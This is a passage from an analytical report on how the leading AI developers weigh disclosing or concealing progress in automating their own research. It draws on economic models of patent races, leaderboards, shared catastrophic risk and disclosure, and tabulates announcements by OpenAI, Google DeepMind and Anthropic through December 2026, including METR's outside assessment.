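The fall in effort could be a discouragement effect, but there are at least two other possible causes. Participants may have waited for someone else to solve the difficult parts, as the drug companies did after 2017, or seen little point in submitting a good idea that competitors could immediately copy. The contest provides no way to separate these causes, because disclosure revealed the content of every result as well as its existence.

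A public leaderboard like the Netflix Prize's, which shows scores but not methods, is closer to the kind of disclosure in Kocourek's race. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied leaderboards in prediction contests on the website Kaggle. Some contestants may give up when they see how far behind they are, while others may work harder to keep or improve their place, but Lemus and Marshall found that a leaderboard improved contest results on average.

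Lemus and Marshall's result suggests that showing who is ahead doesn't necessarily reduce total effort, and that the loss of effort in the TopCoder contest may have been due more to copying. But a leaderboard updates everyone continuously. A firm that chooses when to reveal a single result might discourage its rivals more, especially if they don't know whether it has made further progress since.

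### Applying the evidence to AI developers

Across these settings, a disclosed lead discourages rivals most when it is large and they learn little from it about whether their own research will work. A success by a weaker competitor, or with a similar technology, often encourages them instead. The evidence for this is strongest in drug development, where several differences from AI development probably make discouragement more common.

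A drug company that decides not to compete in one therapeutic area can move its scientists and money to another, and the studies count this as deterrence even if the company does as much research as before. The leading AI developers, however, are mostly trying to build the same kind of general-purpose model. A developer that falls behind could specialize in a narrower product, but it would give up a much larger part of its business than a drug company that cancels one trial.

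Drug companies also have better reasons to believe each other than AI developers do. They must describe in advance what a trial will measure and when, and the law allows fines of $10,000 a day for failing to report the results. An AI developer can choose its measure of research speed after seeing the results, and no similar rule requires it to report them. Rivals may therefore discount its announcements. They also have less reason to wait for its next result, since they don't know when or whether it will appear.

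In Angenendt and Ganglmair's model, firm B can abandon its project because it can license firm A's patented technology. An AI developer usually can't license a competitor's method of automating research, which is another important difference. If the developer learns that such a method exists and gives the competitor a large advantage, it may have to develop its own to stay in business.

Finally, a drug company can cut its losses fairly easily. It usually starts a trial at a few sites and adds more as it goes, and if it stops after Phase 2, it avoids the cost of Phase 3. AI developers often commit to paying for computing long before they use it, as Recursive did in its deal with Amazon. A developer that has made such a commitment would save little by slowing down, even if it knew it was behind.

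## When the intermediate result is a faster way of doing research

Most intermediate results put a firm ahead by a fixed amount, but a method for automating research puts it further ahead every month until others find or copy it. The firm may therefore have more to lose by disclosing the method.

### What a lead in speed is worth

Suppose that a goal needs 24 months of work at normal speed, and that lab A has a method that lets it work twice as fast. A will finish in 12 months. Lab B works at normal speed until it copies the method. (These numbers are illustrative.)

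| When B copies the method | When B finishes | A's lead at the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24 months | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| After 6 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| At once | 12 months | None |

Each month in which only A has the method adds half a month to A's final lead. In that month, A does more work than B by an amount that takes one month at the original speed. B will later do that work in half a month, because the method will have doubled its speed.

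If the method leaks, A keeps the lead it has already built. In the running example from the first section, a leak let B catch up immediately, but here it only stops A from pulling further ahead. A therefore gives up less lead the longer it waits to disclose the method. If B was going to copy the method after 12 months anyway, A loses six months of lead by letting B copy it on the first day, but only one month by letting B copy it after 10 months.

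Now suppose A announces that it has such a method but keeps the details secret. B knows what to look for, assigns more people to the problem and copies the method after 6 months instead of 12. A's lead falls from 6 months to 3. For A to be no worse off, the news would also have to make B work 20% less hard throughout, so that it still finished after 18 months. In general, if disclosure brings copying forward by d months, B has to cut its effort by

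d/(24 + d).

The cut is 4% if B copies one month sooner and 33% if it copies a year sooner.

In Kocourek's race, news of A's breakthrough cut B's effort by about 30%, which would offset B copying the method roughly ten months earlier. But B could save money in that race by working less, which an AI developer often can't. If B instead works 20% harder after the news and copies the method after 6 months, it finishes only one month behind A.

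Slowing down also delays an AI lab less than this example suggests. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs whose computing capacity doubles every six months regardless of what they do. A lab that slows down therefore has more hardware when it reaches the later stages of its research. In the paper's calibration, a lab that would have finished in 18 months finishes in about 22 months if it halves its research computing. To finish three months late, it would have to cut that computing by about 40%.

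Progress accelerates in Gan's calibration because better AI speeds up the research. A lab needs about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway along the paper's scale of capability. A rival three months behind is only halfway when the leader finishes, so even the three-month lead in the table could be large.

### A rival that changes its method

Kim and Poggi study a race in which the intermediate result is a faster technology. Their main example is COVID-19 vaccines. Oxford–AstraZeneca and Janssen used viral vectors, an existing technology. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech first had to learn how to make a vaccine from mRNA, but that method was faster once they had learned it.

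Three hazard rates describe the race. A firm finishes the product at the old rate, L, with the existing technology and at the new rate, H, with the faster one. It finds the faster technology at the discovery rate, μ, if it puts all its resources into searching. Until it finds the faster technology, it must divide fixed resources between searching and developing the product with the existing technology. It can't save money by slowing down, because it pays the same running cost until the race ends.

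Suppose L is 1 a year, H is 4 and μ is 2. Finishing with the old technology takes 12 months on average. Finding the new technology takes 6 months on average and finishing with it takes another 3, so the new route saves 3 months and both firms start by searching for the new technology.

Whether a firm should keep searching depends on how soon its rival is likely to finish. Kim and Poggi derive a threshold for the rival's finishing rate, above which the firm should give up the search and use the old technology:

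μ × H × (1/L − 1/μ − 1/H).

The expression in brackets is the average time the new route saves, which here is a quarter of a year. The threshold is therefore 2 × 4 × ¼ = 2.

Once A has the new technology, it finishes at a rate of 4, well above the threshold. If B keeps searching, it has a one-in-three chance of finding the technology before A finishes, and then an even chance of winning, or 17% overall. If B uses the old technology instead, its chance of winning is 20%. A rival that learns of the discovery will therefore stop searching and use the old technology, which Kim and Poggi call a fall-back strategy.

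If A says nothing, B keeps searching. B grows more confident over time that A has the technology, but its estimate of that probability has a ceiling, as in Kocourek's race. Here the ceiling is μ/H, or 50%. B therefore never expects A to finish at a rate above 2, so the search still seems worthwhile to B. A's chance of winning is 83% if it stays silent and 80% if it reveals the discovery.

A would lose by disclosing even though B copies nothing and works no harder, because the news would stop B from wasting its time.

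This depends on how long the search takes. With the old and new rates unchanged, neither firm would search at all if finding the technology took more than about seven months on average. If it took less than four and a half months, B would keep searching regardless of what it knew about A. In both cases, news of A's discovery wouldn't change what B did, so A would have no such reason to hide it.

### Licensing or secrecy

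With a patent, A can sell B a license to the new technology. If both firms have it, one of them will finish in a month and a half on average, compared with about two and a half months if B uses the old technology. Finishing sooner saves both firms money, and A can collect the savings through the license fee. But B won't pay a fee that leaves it worse off than refusing the license and rushing ahead with the old technology. By patenting, A shows B that rushing is its best alternative to a license, which weakens A's bargaining position.

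The table shows what A can expect to earn after making the discovery if the prize is 100. These earnings also depend on the prior-user rights described earlier, because without them A would have to pay B for a license if A hid its discovery and B later found and patented the same technology.

| Research cost per firm, per year | A patents and licenses | A hides it, and its prior-user rights are certain to hold | A hides it, and its prior-user rights have a 50% chance of holding |
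|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 76.1 |

Hiding the discovery gives A a better chance of winning, which is worth more when the prize is larger. Licensing saves research costs, and the saving doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Kim and Poggi's formulas imply that, if A's prior-user rights are certain to hold, A should license when the prize is less than 4.75 times a year's research costs. If the rights have an 80% chance of holding, the limit rises to about 12 times. If the chance is less than two-thirds, A should always license, because secrecy is too risky.

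So firms conceal when both the prize and the protection for secret users are large, and otherwise they patent and license. Kim and Poggi's proof that both firms may always conceal covers only cases where the threshold is between the discovery rate and the new rate, and the example is at the edge of this range. Raising the discovery rate from 2 to 2.4 puts the example inside the range, with a threshold of 3.2. Even then, the prize and the protection have to be somewhat larger than the limits above for firms to always conceal. Between those limits and the larger values, firms patent only some of their discoveries.

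Secrecy delays the product. In the example, the first firm finishes after 4.5 months on average if the firms share the new technology as soon as one finds it, and after 5.5 months if they both hide it. Kim and Poggi therefore warn that a very large prize can slow innovation. Firms do no research if the prize is small. They do research and share it if the prize is moderate, but become secretive if it is very large.

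### Waiting while a discovery gains value

A firm that intends to disclose still has to choose when. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) studies firms whose breakthroughs are private and gain value as the firms develop them, quickly at first and then more slowly. Any firm can patent at any time, which ends the race and reveals its technology to future competitors.

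Suppose a discovery gains 10% in value in the first month, and this growth rate falls by one percentage point every month. If another firm patents first, the discovery becomes worthless. Ignoring interest, the firm should wait as long as the growth rate is higher than the monthly chance that a rival patents. If that chance is 2%, it should wait eight months, and if it is 5%, only five. (These numbers are illustrative.)

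Hopenhayn and Squintani call this pressure the fear of pre-emption, and show that it can make firms disclose earlier than is best for society. Other forces make them disclose too late. A firm with a secret discovery doesn't bear the costs of rivals still searching for the same thing. It may also ignore what later inventors would gain from seeing its work, especially if it expects to leave the field.

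When the researchers fitted the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, fear of pre-emption was stronger. The ideal research period was 43% longer than the one breeders chose, and the innovations they patented had 62% of the ideal value. There is little direct evidence on how strong this fear is in other industries. Cohen and colleagues (2000), whom Hopenhayn and Squintani cite, surveyed 1,478 research labs in US manufacturing and found that firms tended to delay disclosure when they were not in a patent race.

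An AI lab with a method for automating research has a similar reason to wait. In the speed example, its lead grows by half a month with every month of secrecy, and it can use the faster research to improve the method. It also has less to fear from pre-emption than a seed breeder. A rival that announces the same method first may win the attention of investors and recruits, but the lab can keep using its own version unless the rival also patents the method and enforces the patent.

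### How well AI development fits these models

In Gill's model, and in Song and Zhao's, a firm's choice whether to disclose matters because it can make a rival quit. The leading AI developers are few and well funded, and seem unlikely to quit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. In markets above a critical size, the firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, similarly describes a contest in which the winner takes most of the market and firms invest too much. A company that stays in such a race despite poor prospects probably won't quit just because a competitor has pulled ahead.

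A lab that learns of a rival's lead in research automation may well change what it is working on. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive declared an internal "code red" and moved resources away from planned products. Kim and Poggi's firm B responds similarly, using news of a rival to decide where to put its fixed resources. For the lab, the equivalent would be to stop building its own research agents and put the staff and computing into its next model.

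The lab would have less reason to do this if it expected to automate its own research soon. Leading developers build on the same transformer design and read the same papers, so they may well arrive at similar methods independently. If B would find A's method within two months anyway, disclosure can shorten A's lead by at most one month, and B would need to slow down by only 8% to make up for it. Secrecy is most valuable when a rival would need many months to find the method. In Kim and Poggi's model, it also matters whether the rival is still wasting effort on the search.

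Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that similar technology also makes firms more likely to release AI too early, because each wants to be first. But firms may wait to learn from a rival's experience, as the drug companies did with each other's trials.

Staff can carry an undisclosed method to a competitor. Jeff Dean left Google to co-found Discovery Loop, and several of Recursive's founders had worked at other laboratories. When people move this often, a lab can't be sure of keeping a method to itself for a year, and its rivals probably suspect that it has one. In Jansen's model, such suspicion makes disclosure less useful. If a rival already thinks there is an 80% chance that A has the better method, A gains by confirming it only if the rival can copy less than 10% of the benefit.

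Labs also reveal progress by releasing models. A much better model shows competitors that the lab's research has gone well, though they can't easily tell whether automated research, more computing power or one good idea was responsible. A lab could hide its progress for longer by keeping its best models for internal use, but it would lose revenue. Most labs therefore have to decide whether to announce a lead in research automation before a release makes rivals suspect it.

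Finally, AI development has no single finish line. Customers can switch to a model that comes out later, so finishing first helps a lab but doesn't guarantee that it will lead the market. In Gan's calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize by about 2.5. A can therefore lose by letting B copy the method after 6 months instead of 12, even though in the table at the start of this section A finishes first unless B copies the method at once. A would lose nothing from the earlier copying if the first lab to finish took the whole prize and research involved no luck.

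In the speed example, this gives A a 71% chance of winning if it finishes 12 months ahead of B, 61% if it finishes 6 months ahead and 56% if it finishes 3 months ahead. Earlier copying would lower A's chance by about five percentage points. Gan chose the value of a head start to make labs in the model race at an assumed speed, so these percentages are not estimates of how customers behave.

Because the race has no finish line, a research method is also more valuable than most intermediate results. A battery maker's new chemistry may have little use once the car is on sale, but a lab that has automated its research can use the same system to build its next model. A rival that copies the system therefore removes an advantage that might have lasted several generations of models.

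### Racing toward a shared danger

The models so far cover only who wins. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that harmed every lab, visible progress would also affect how much risk the labs took.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about their own capabilities and each other's. In their model, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. In a simple case, two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each chooses a safety level s, also between 0 and 1. The team with the higher value of capability minus s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gains only if it wins and there is no disaster.

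| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 67% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% |

In this case, the extra danger comes entirely from teams learning their own capability, because a weak team knows it can win only by taking risks. If the teams then reveal their capabilities to each other, the average risk stays the same, but the risk in any particular race changes. A team with a capability of 0.8 that doesn't know its rival's will choose a safety level of 0.4. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.3, it can raise its safety level to 0.5 and still win. If the rival's capability is 0.7, it has to cut the level to 0.1.

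Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that rivals may take fewer risks when they learn that their capabilities are far apart and more risks when they learn that they are closely matched. Disclosing a narrow lead is therefore more dangerous than disclosing a wide one.

Even a warning about danger can make rivals hurry if they take it as a sign of progress, as in Ding's model. Rivals may also disbelieve the warning. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, labs suspect each other of exaggerating risks to gain an advantage, so even strong evidence of danger may not lead them to act together.

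### When rivals can respond to what they see

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so it cannot react if a rival becomes reckless. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speed at any time. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. The firms may agree to go no faster than safety research, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will start racing.

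This threat works only if the firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and release them after a fixed delay. If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival doesn't respond until the first faster model comes out. The firm keeps the lead it has gained by then, even if its rival starts to race.

Suppose that a year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 and divides its rival's by 2.2. Safety research advances half as fast as AI development can, and the firms discount profits at 30% a year. The paper's formulas then give the longest release delay at which both firms will still hold back. (These numbers are illustrative.)

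| Hazard rate of disaster once AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms hold back |
|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | They race even with no delay |
| 0.15 a year | 7 months |
| 0.20 a year | 14 months |
| 0.60 a year | Any delay |

A firm that secretly raced for 14 months would gain a lead equal to 7 months of full-speed work. With a hazard rate of 0.20, that lead is just small enough for the danger to outweigh the extra profit.

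Firms in the middle of this range can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before they release a model. Each gives up the chance to build a secret lead, but can then trust the other to hold back. They don't have to reveal their methods, since each only needs to know how far the other has got. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could track progress from inside the company. The other firm would also have to learn what the evaluator found for the threat to work. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for outside audits but, as Gan notes, does not require anyone to publish the results.

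More transparency can also make cooperation harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can only stop for good and may each fear that the other never will. If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps going, so both may race until disaster strikes. If news travels somewhat faster, each firm may wait to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms trust each other only moderately, this waiting can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible. If news travels fast enough, stopping early becomes possible again.

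*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a greater risk of catastrophe widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which firms deploy AI early even though they expect to lose by it, rather than deterring them from racing. Waiting is worth little when the winner takes nearly everything, and a firm that waits still suffers if its rival causes a catastrophe.

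The two views differ over what a firm can achieve by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer for a while, and its rival may pause too. If a rival would go ahead regardless, showing it more of the leader's progress would not make either firm safer.

### If every lab published everything

The disclosures in Fudenberg and Koh's model reveal how far each firm has progressed. Gan considers what would happen if every lab also published all its findings about AI capabilities as soon as it made them. In the model, this slows the labs down, even though each lab could use the others' work.

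Labs that keep their findings private have two reasons to go faster than would be best for them as a group. Each wants to win customers from the others, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If they all publish everything immediately, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer wins customers. And because every lab's research moves all of them forward together, each lab weighs the whole danger against its own benefit from finishing sooner.

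| | Computing used for capability research | Time to the goal | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race with private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Findings stay private, but finishing first brings no commercial advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Every lab publishes everything at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The bottom row shows the pace the labs would choose if they could set one rule for all of them. The figures depend heavily on the 75% risk in the top row, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best common rule reduces it to about 4%. The model also assumes that labs keep the same research share throughout and gain nothing from serving customers along the way. These assumptions probably make such extreme slowdowns look more attractive than they would be.

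Gan points out that real publication falls short of this ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and a lab that withholds some of its research can still get ahead. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also read the published results.

A lab can't achieve the same result if it is the only one to publish. It would help its rivals catch up, as in the speed example, while they kept their own findings secret and could still pull ahead. Announcing that its research now moves twice as fast, without sharing the method, would do even less to slow the race in Gan's model, because the other labs would be no closer to catching up and would still have customers to lose.

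## What AI developers have revealed and withheld about automated research

A developer that wants rivals to know it leads in research automation, without helping them catch up, should publish how much faster its research has become but not how it achieved this. AI companies have made enough announcements since 2023 for us to check whether they behave this way. In a few cases we can also see what their rivals did next.

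### From GPT-4 to the automated intern

In March 2023 OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which gave its new model's scores on many exams and benchmarks. It left out the model's size, its training data and how much computing OpenAI used to train it, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report also revealed to rivals that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing, but it gave few details about how to do this. This ability speeds up research, because a company can test ideas on small models and waste fewer large training runs.

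Google decided in 2023 to share its findings less freely, and it later tightened its rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. In the speed example from the last section, a lab keeps whatever lead it has built by the time its rivals get the method, so a six-month delay can be valuable even if the paper then reveals everything.

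A month later Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The paper described the method well enough for outside programmers to release open-source imitations, such as OpenEvolve, within weeks.

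Google gave away less than this suggests. It had already spent more than a year using one of AlphaEvolve's improvements, a better way to schedule work in its data centers. If a rival had copied the method and cut its training time by 1%, as Google did, the race would hardly have changed.

OpenAI took the opposite approach in October 2025 and announced its goals before achieving them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He admitted that OpenAI might fail completely, but argued that the public had an interest in knowing its plans. Investors and suppliers also had an interest in those plans, because Altman described computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion on the same day.

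OpenAI announced the intern on schedule, in September 2026. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the company uses "intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI still aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI both defined "research intern" and decided whether its system met the definition. Its claim that the system did is plausible, given that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the system met the definition on time or six months late, whereas anyone could see that Boeing's 787 was late, because it wasn't carrying passengers.

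### Claude Mythos Preview

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 gave rivals much more information. Anthropic warned about software vulnerabilities, restricted access to the model, and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. Ding notes that Anthropic published summaries of the model's benchmark results but shared details of unfixed vulnerabilities through confidential channels. Rivals therefore did not have to infer Mythos Preview's abilities from the warning, whereas rivals in Ding's model do.

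Anthropic also reported that the model made its employees about four times as productive, but it was unclear what this meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one straightforward reading, that all of Anthropic's AI assistance was as valuable to it as having its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. It judges so large an effect very unlikely.

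Anthropic's estimates of the pace of progress were just as hard to interpret. They were based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores were rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months before Mythos Preview, so the higher figure depends heavily on one new model.

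### A year of figures from Anthropic

Anthropic has published more numbers about automated research than its main competitors, but outsiders have found several of them inadequate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answering such surveys are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

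By early July, Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

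The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

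In September Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising. ABC News reports that the company encouraged its competitors to share similar figures.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the most detailed outside study of automated research at an AI company so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, along with data on its headcount, the computing power it used for training and how its staff used AI. They did not get to try the unreleased models and had not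 asked to.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the benchmark index.

| METR's analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
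|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% range, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The lowest estimate in the table, 1.1 in the third row, would mean almost no acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less well adapted to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

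The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. Rivals could already test Anthropic's public models, so the unreleased models' scores were the part of the analysis they were least likely to know.

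The acceleration is harder to explain than to measure. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the earlier criticism of Anthropic's survey applies to it too.

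Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redacted evidence included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be especially useful to a competitor, because knowing whether a faster rival was short of computing power, staff or ideas would help it decide where to spend its own money.

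Rivals learned roughly how much faster Anthropic's research had become, but METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." METR took no payment for the work, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

The figure of two is also limited as a signal to rivals because it compares Anthropic with its own past, not with OpenAI or Google. If their research has sped up just as much, Anthropic has no lead in research automation. OpenAI knows how much its own research has sped up, so it can compare the two speedups, which the public can't do.

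### Working backwards from a published number

Outsiders can learn more from a published figure than the company intended to reveal. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher expressing a personal view, used Anthropic's code figure to estimate how much more its researchers were getting done. Coding is only part of their job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. But in every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

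Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of 1%, and nothing else changes. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. This example is not one of Kwa's models, and it assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the true effect is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

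Cotra, who also works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, made a similar calculation from the twofold figure. AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only the researchers speed up, they must work four to nine times as fast, because the required speedup is the square of the improvement in algorithms.

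Cotra then accounts for ideas becoming harder to find and gets about ten times. This is close to the 12 times that staff reported in the polls, but Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain, and neither figure is strong evidence for the other.

A month later, another Anthropic disclosure made it possible to refine the calculation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the recent growth in model capabilities had come from better algorithms. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing it used. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

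Let a be the share of past progress that came from better algorithms. For overall progress to double while computing grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve

1 + 1/a

times as fast. If a is one half, they must improve three times as fast, and researchers must be nine times as fast. If a is four fifths, as Kaplan's statement might suggest, the figures are 2.25 and about five. (Kaplan's word "dominated" does not give an exact share.) So someone who believes Kaplan should probably lower Cotra's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, even though the overall pace is the same.

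Kaplan's statement also gives other developers information about feasibility, as A's success does in Choi's model. A smaller developer might have assumed it could not afford to train a model as good as Claude. It has now learned that training one takes less computing than most people thought, though it may still be unable to pay for the experiments needed to find the right algorithms.

### A two-week wait

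On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He gave no figure for how much the models speed up that research, but the announcement implies that Anthropic normally uses new models to help develop their successors soon enough for a two-week delay to matter.

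Anthropic loses little by waiting if each model is only slightly more useful than the last. As a hypothetical example, if a new model would speed up research by 10%, waiting two weeks to use it would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days' work. If the speedup were 50%, the loss would be seven days. A rival could learn something about the speedup from how long Anthropic keeps to the policy, since Anthropic loses more by waiting when the new model is more useful.

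Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is waiting. But METR received the dates when past models became available to most employees, and an evaluator with the same access could compare such dates with the date each model was first used for capabilities research.

### Do developers publish the size and hide the method?

The table covers the disclosures described so far, apart from the risk reports. Every disclosure in the table except OpenAI's target dates revealed that a result or practice existed.

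| Date | Disclosure | What it revealed about size | What it revealed about method | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 report | Test scores, and how small a model could predict some of them | Very little | Rivals judging how far behind they were |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve paper | 1% less training time for Gemini | Most of it | Anyone with a good language model and a task that software can score |
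| October 2025 | OpenAI's target dates | Nothing | Nothing | Investors, recruits and rivals making plans |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | A fourfold gain in staff productivity | Nothing | Selected defenders could use the model, and rivals could use the benchmark scores |
| By July 2026 | Anthropic's code figure | Eight times as much merged code | Nothing | Forecasters and rivals |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's research intern | Tasks of up to a few days | Nothing | Rivals comparing their own agents |
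| September 2026 | Claude's share of research | 26% of model research and development | Nothing | Forecasters and rivals |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment | About twice the earlier pace | Very little | Governments, investors and rivals |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nothing directly | Nothing | Rivals considering a similar rule |
| December 2026 | Kaplan's statement | Most 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations | That algorithms mattered most, but not which ones | Smaller developers and lawmakers |

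The leading developers mostly hide their methods. Google's paper on AlphaEvolve is the clear exception, and the speedup it reported was tiny compared with Anthropic's. This fits the theory that a firm shares a method when it has little to lose, but a single paper can't establish that theory. AlphaEvolve also solved mathematical problems, which gave its creators a scientific reason to publish. The start-up Recursive is a partial exception because it released its system's findings but not the system.

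AI developers are much less consistent about publishing the size of the speedup. Most of the figures in the table come from Anthropic. OpenAI described what its research intern could do but not how much faster the intern made its research. In August even Anthropic published a less informative figure than it had, and in November it redacted much of the evidence for METR's estimate.

The companies also choose what to measure. The amount of merged code, the share of research that Claude leads and growth in benchmark scores can rise at different rates, so a reader can't use them to rank two developers. According to ABC News, the companies don't agree on what recursive self-improvement means. Some use the term for any help that AI gives in improving models, and others only for a fully autonomous process. A developer that picks its own measure and definition can claim a lead that a competitor would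 not accept.

A more basic weakness of the table is that it contains only what developers chose to reveal. A company that had doubled its research speed and told nobody would not appear in it. Journalists and researchers can uncover some of what companies withhold. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described an outside report on how companies that warn about self-improving AI are working to build it. But outsiders can more easily discover that a company is automating its research than measure how well the automation works.

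### Signs of a response from rivals

AlphaEvolve was copied the most quickly, but the programmers who released imitations were not competing with Google to build the best model. Google's main rivals may have built something similar privately, or may already have had it.

In February, OpenAI started a program that gives trusted cybersecurity specialists access to its models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later, and OpenAI then expanded the program. The expansion may have been an attempt to match Anthropic, but Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The expansion was also a defensive step, so it would not hurt Anthropic the way hurried research would.

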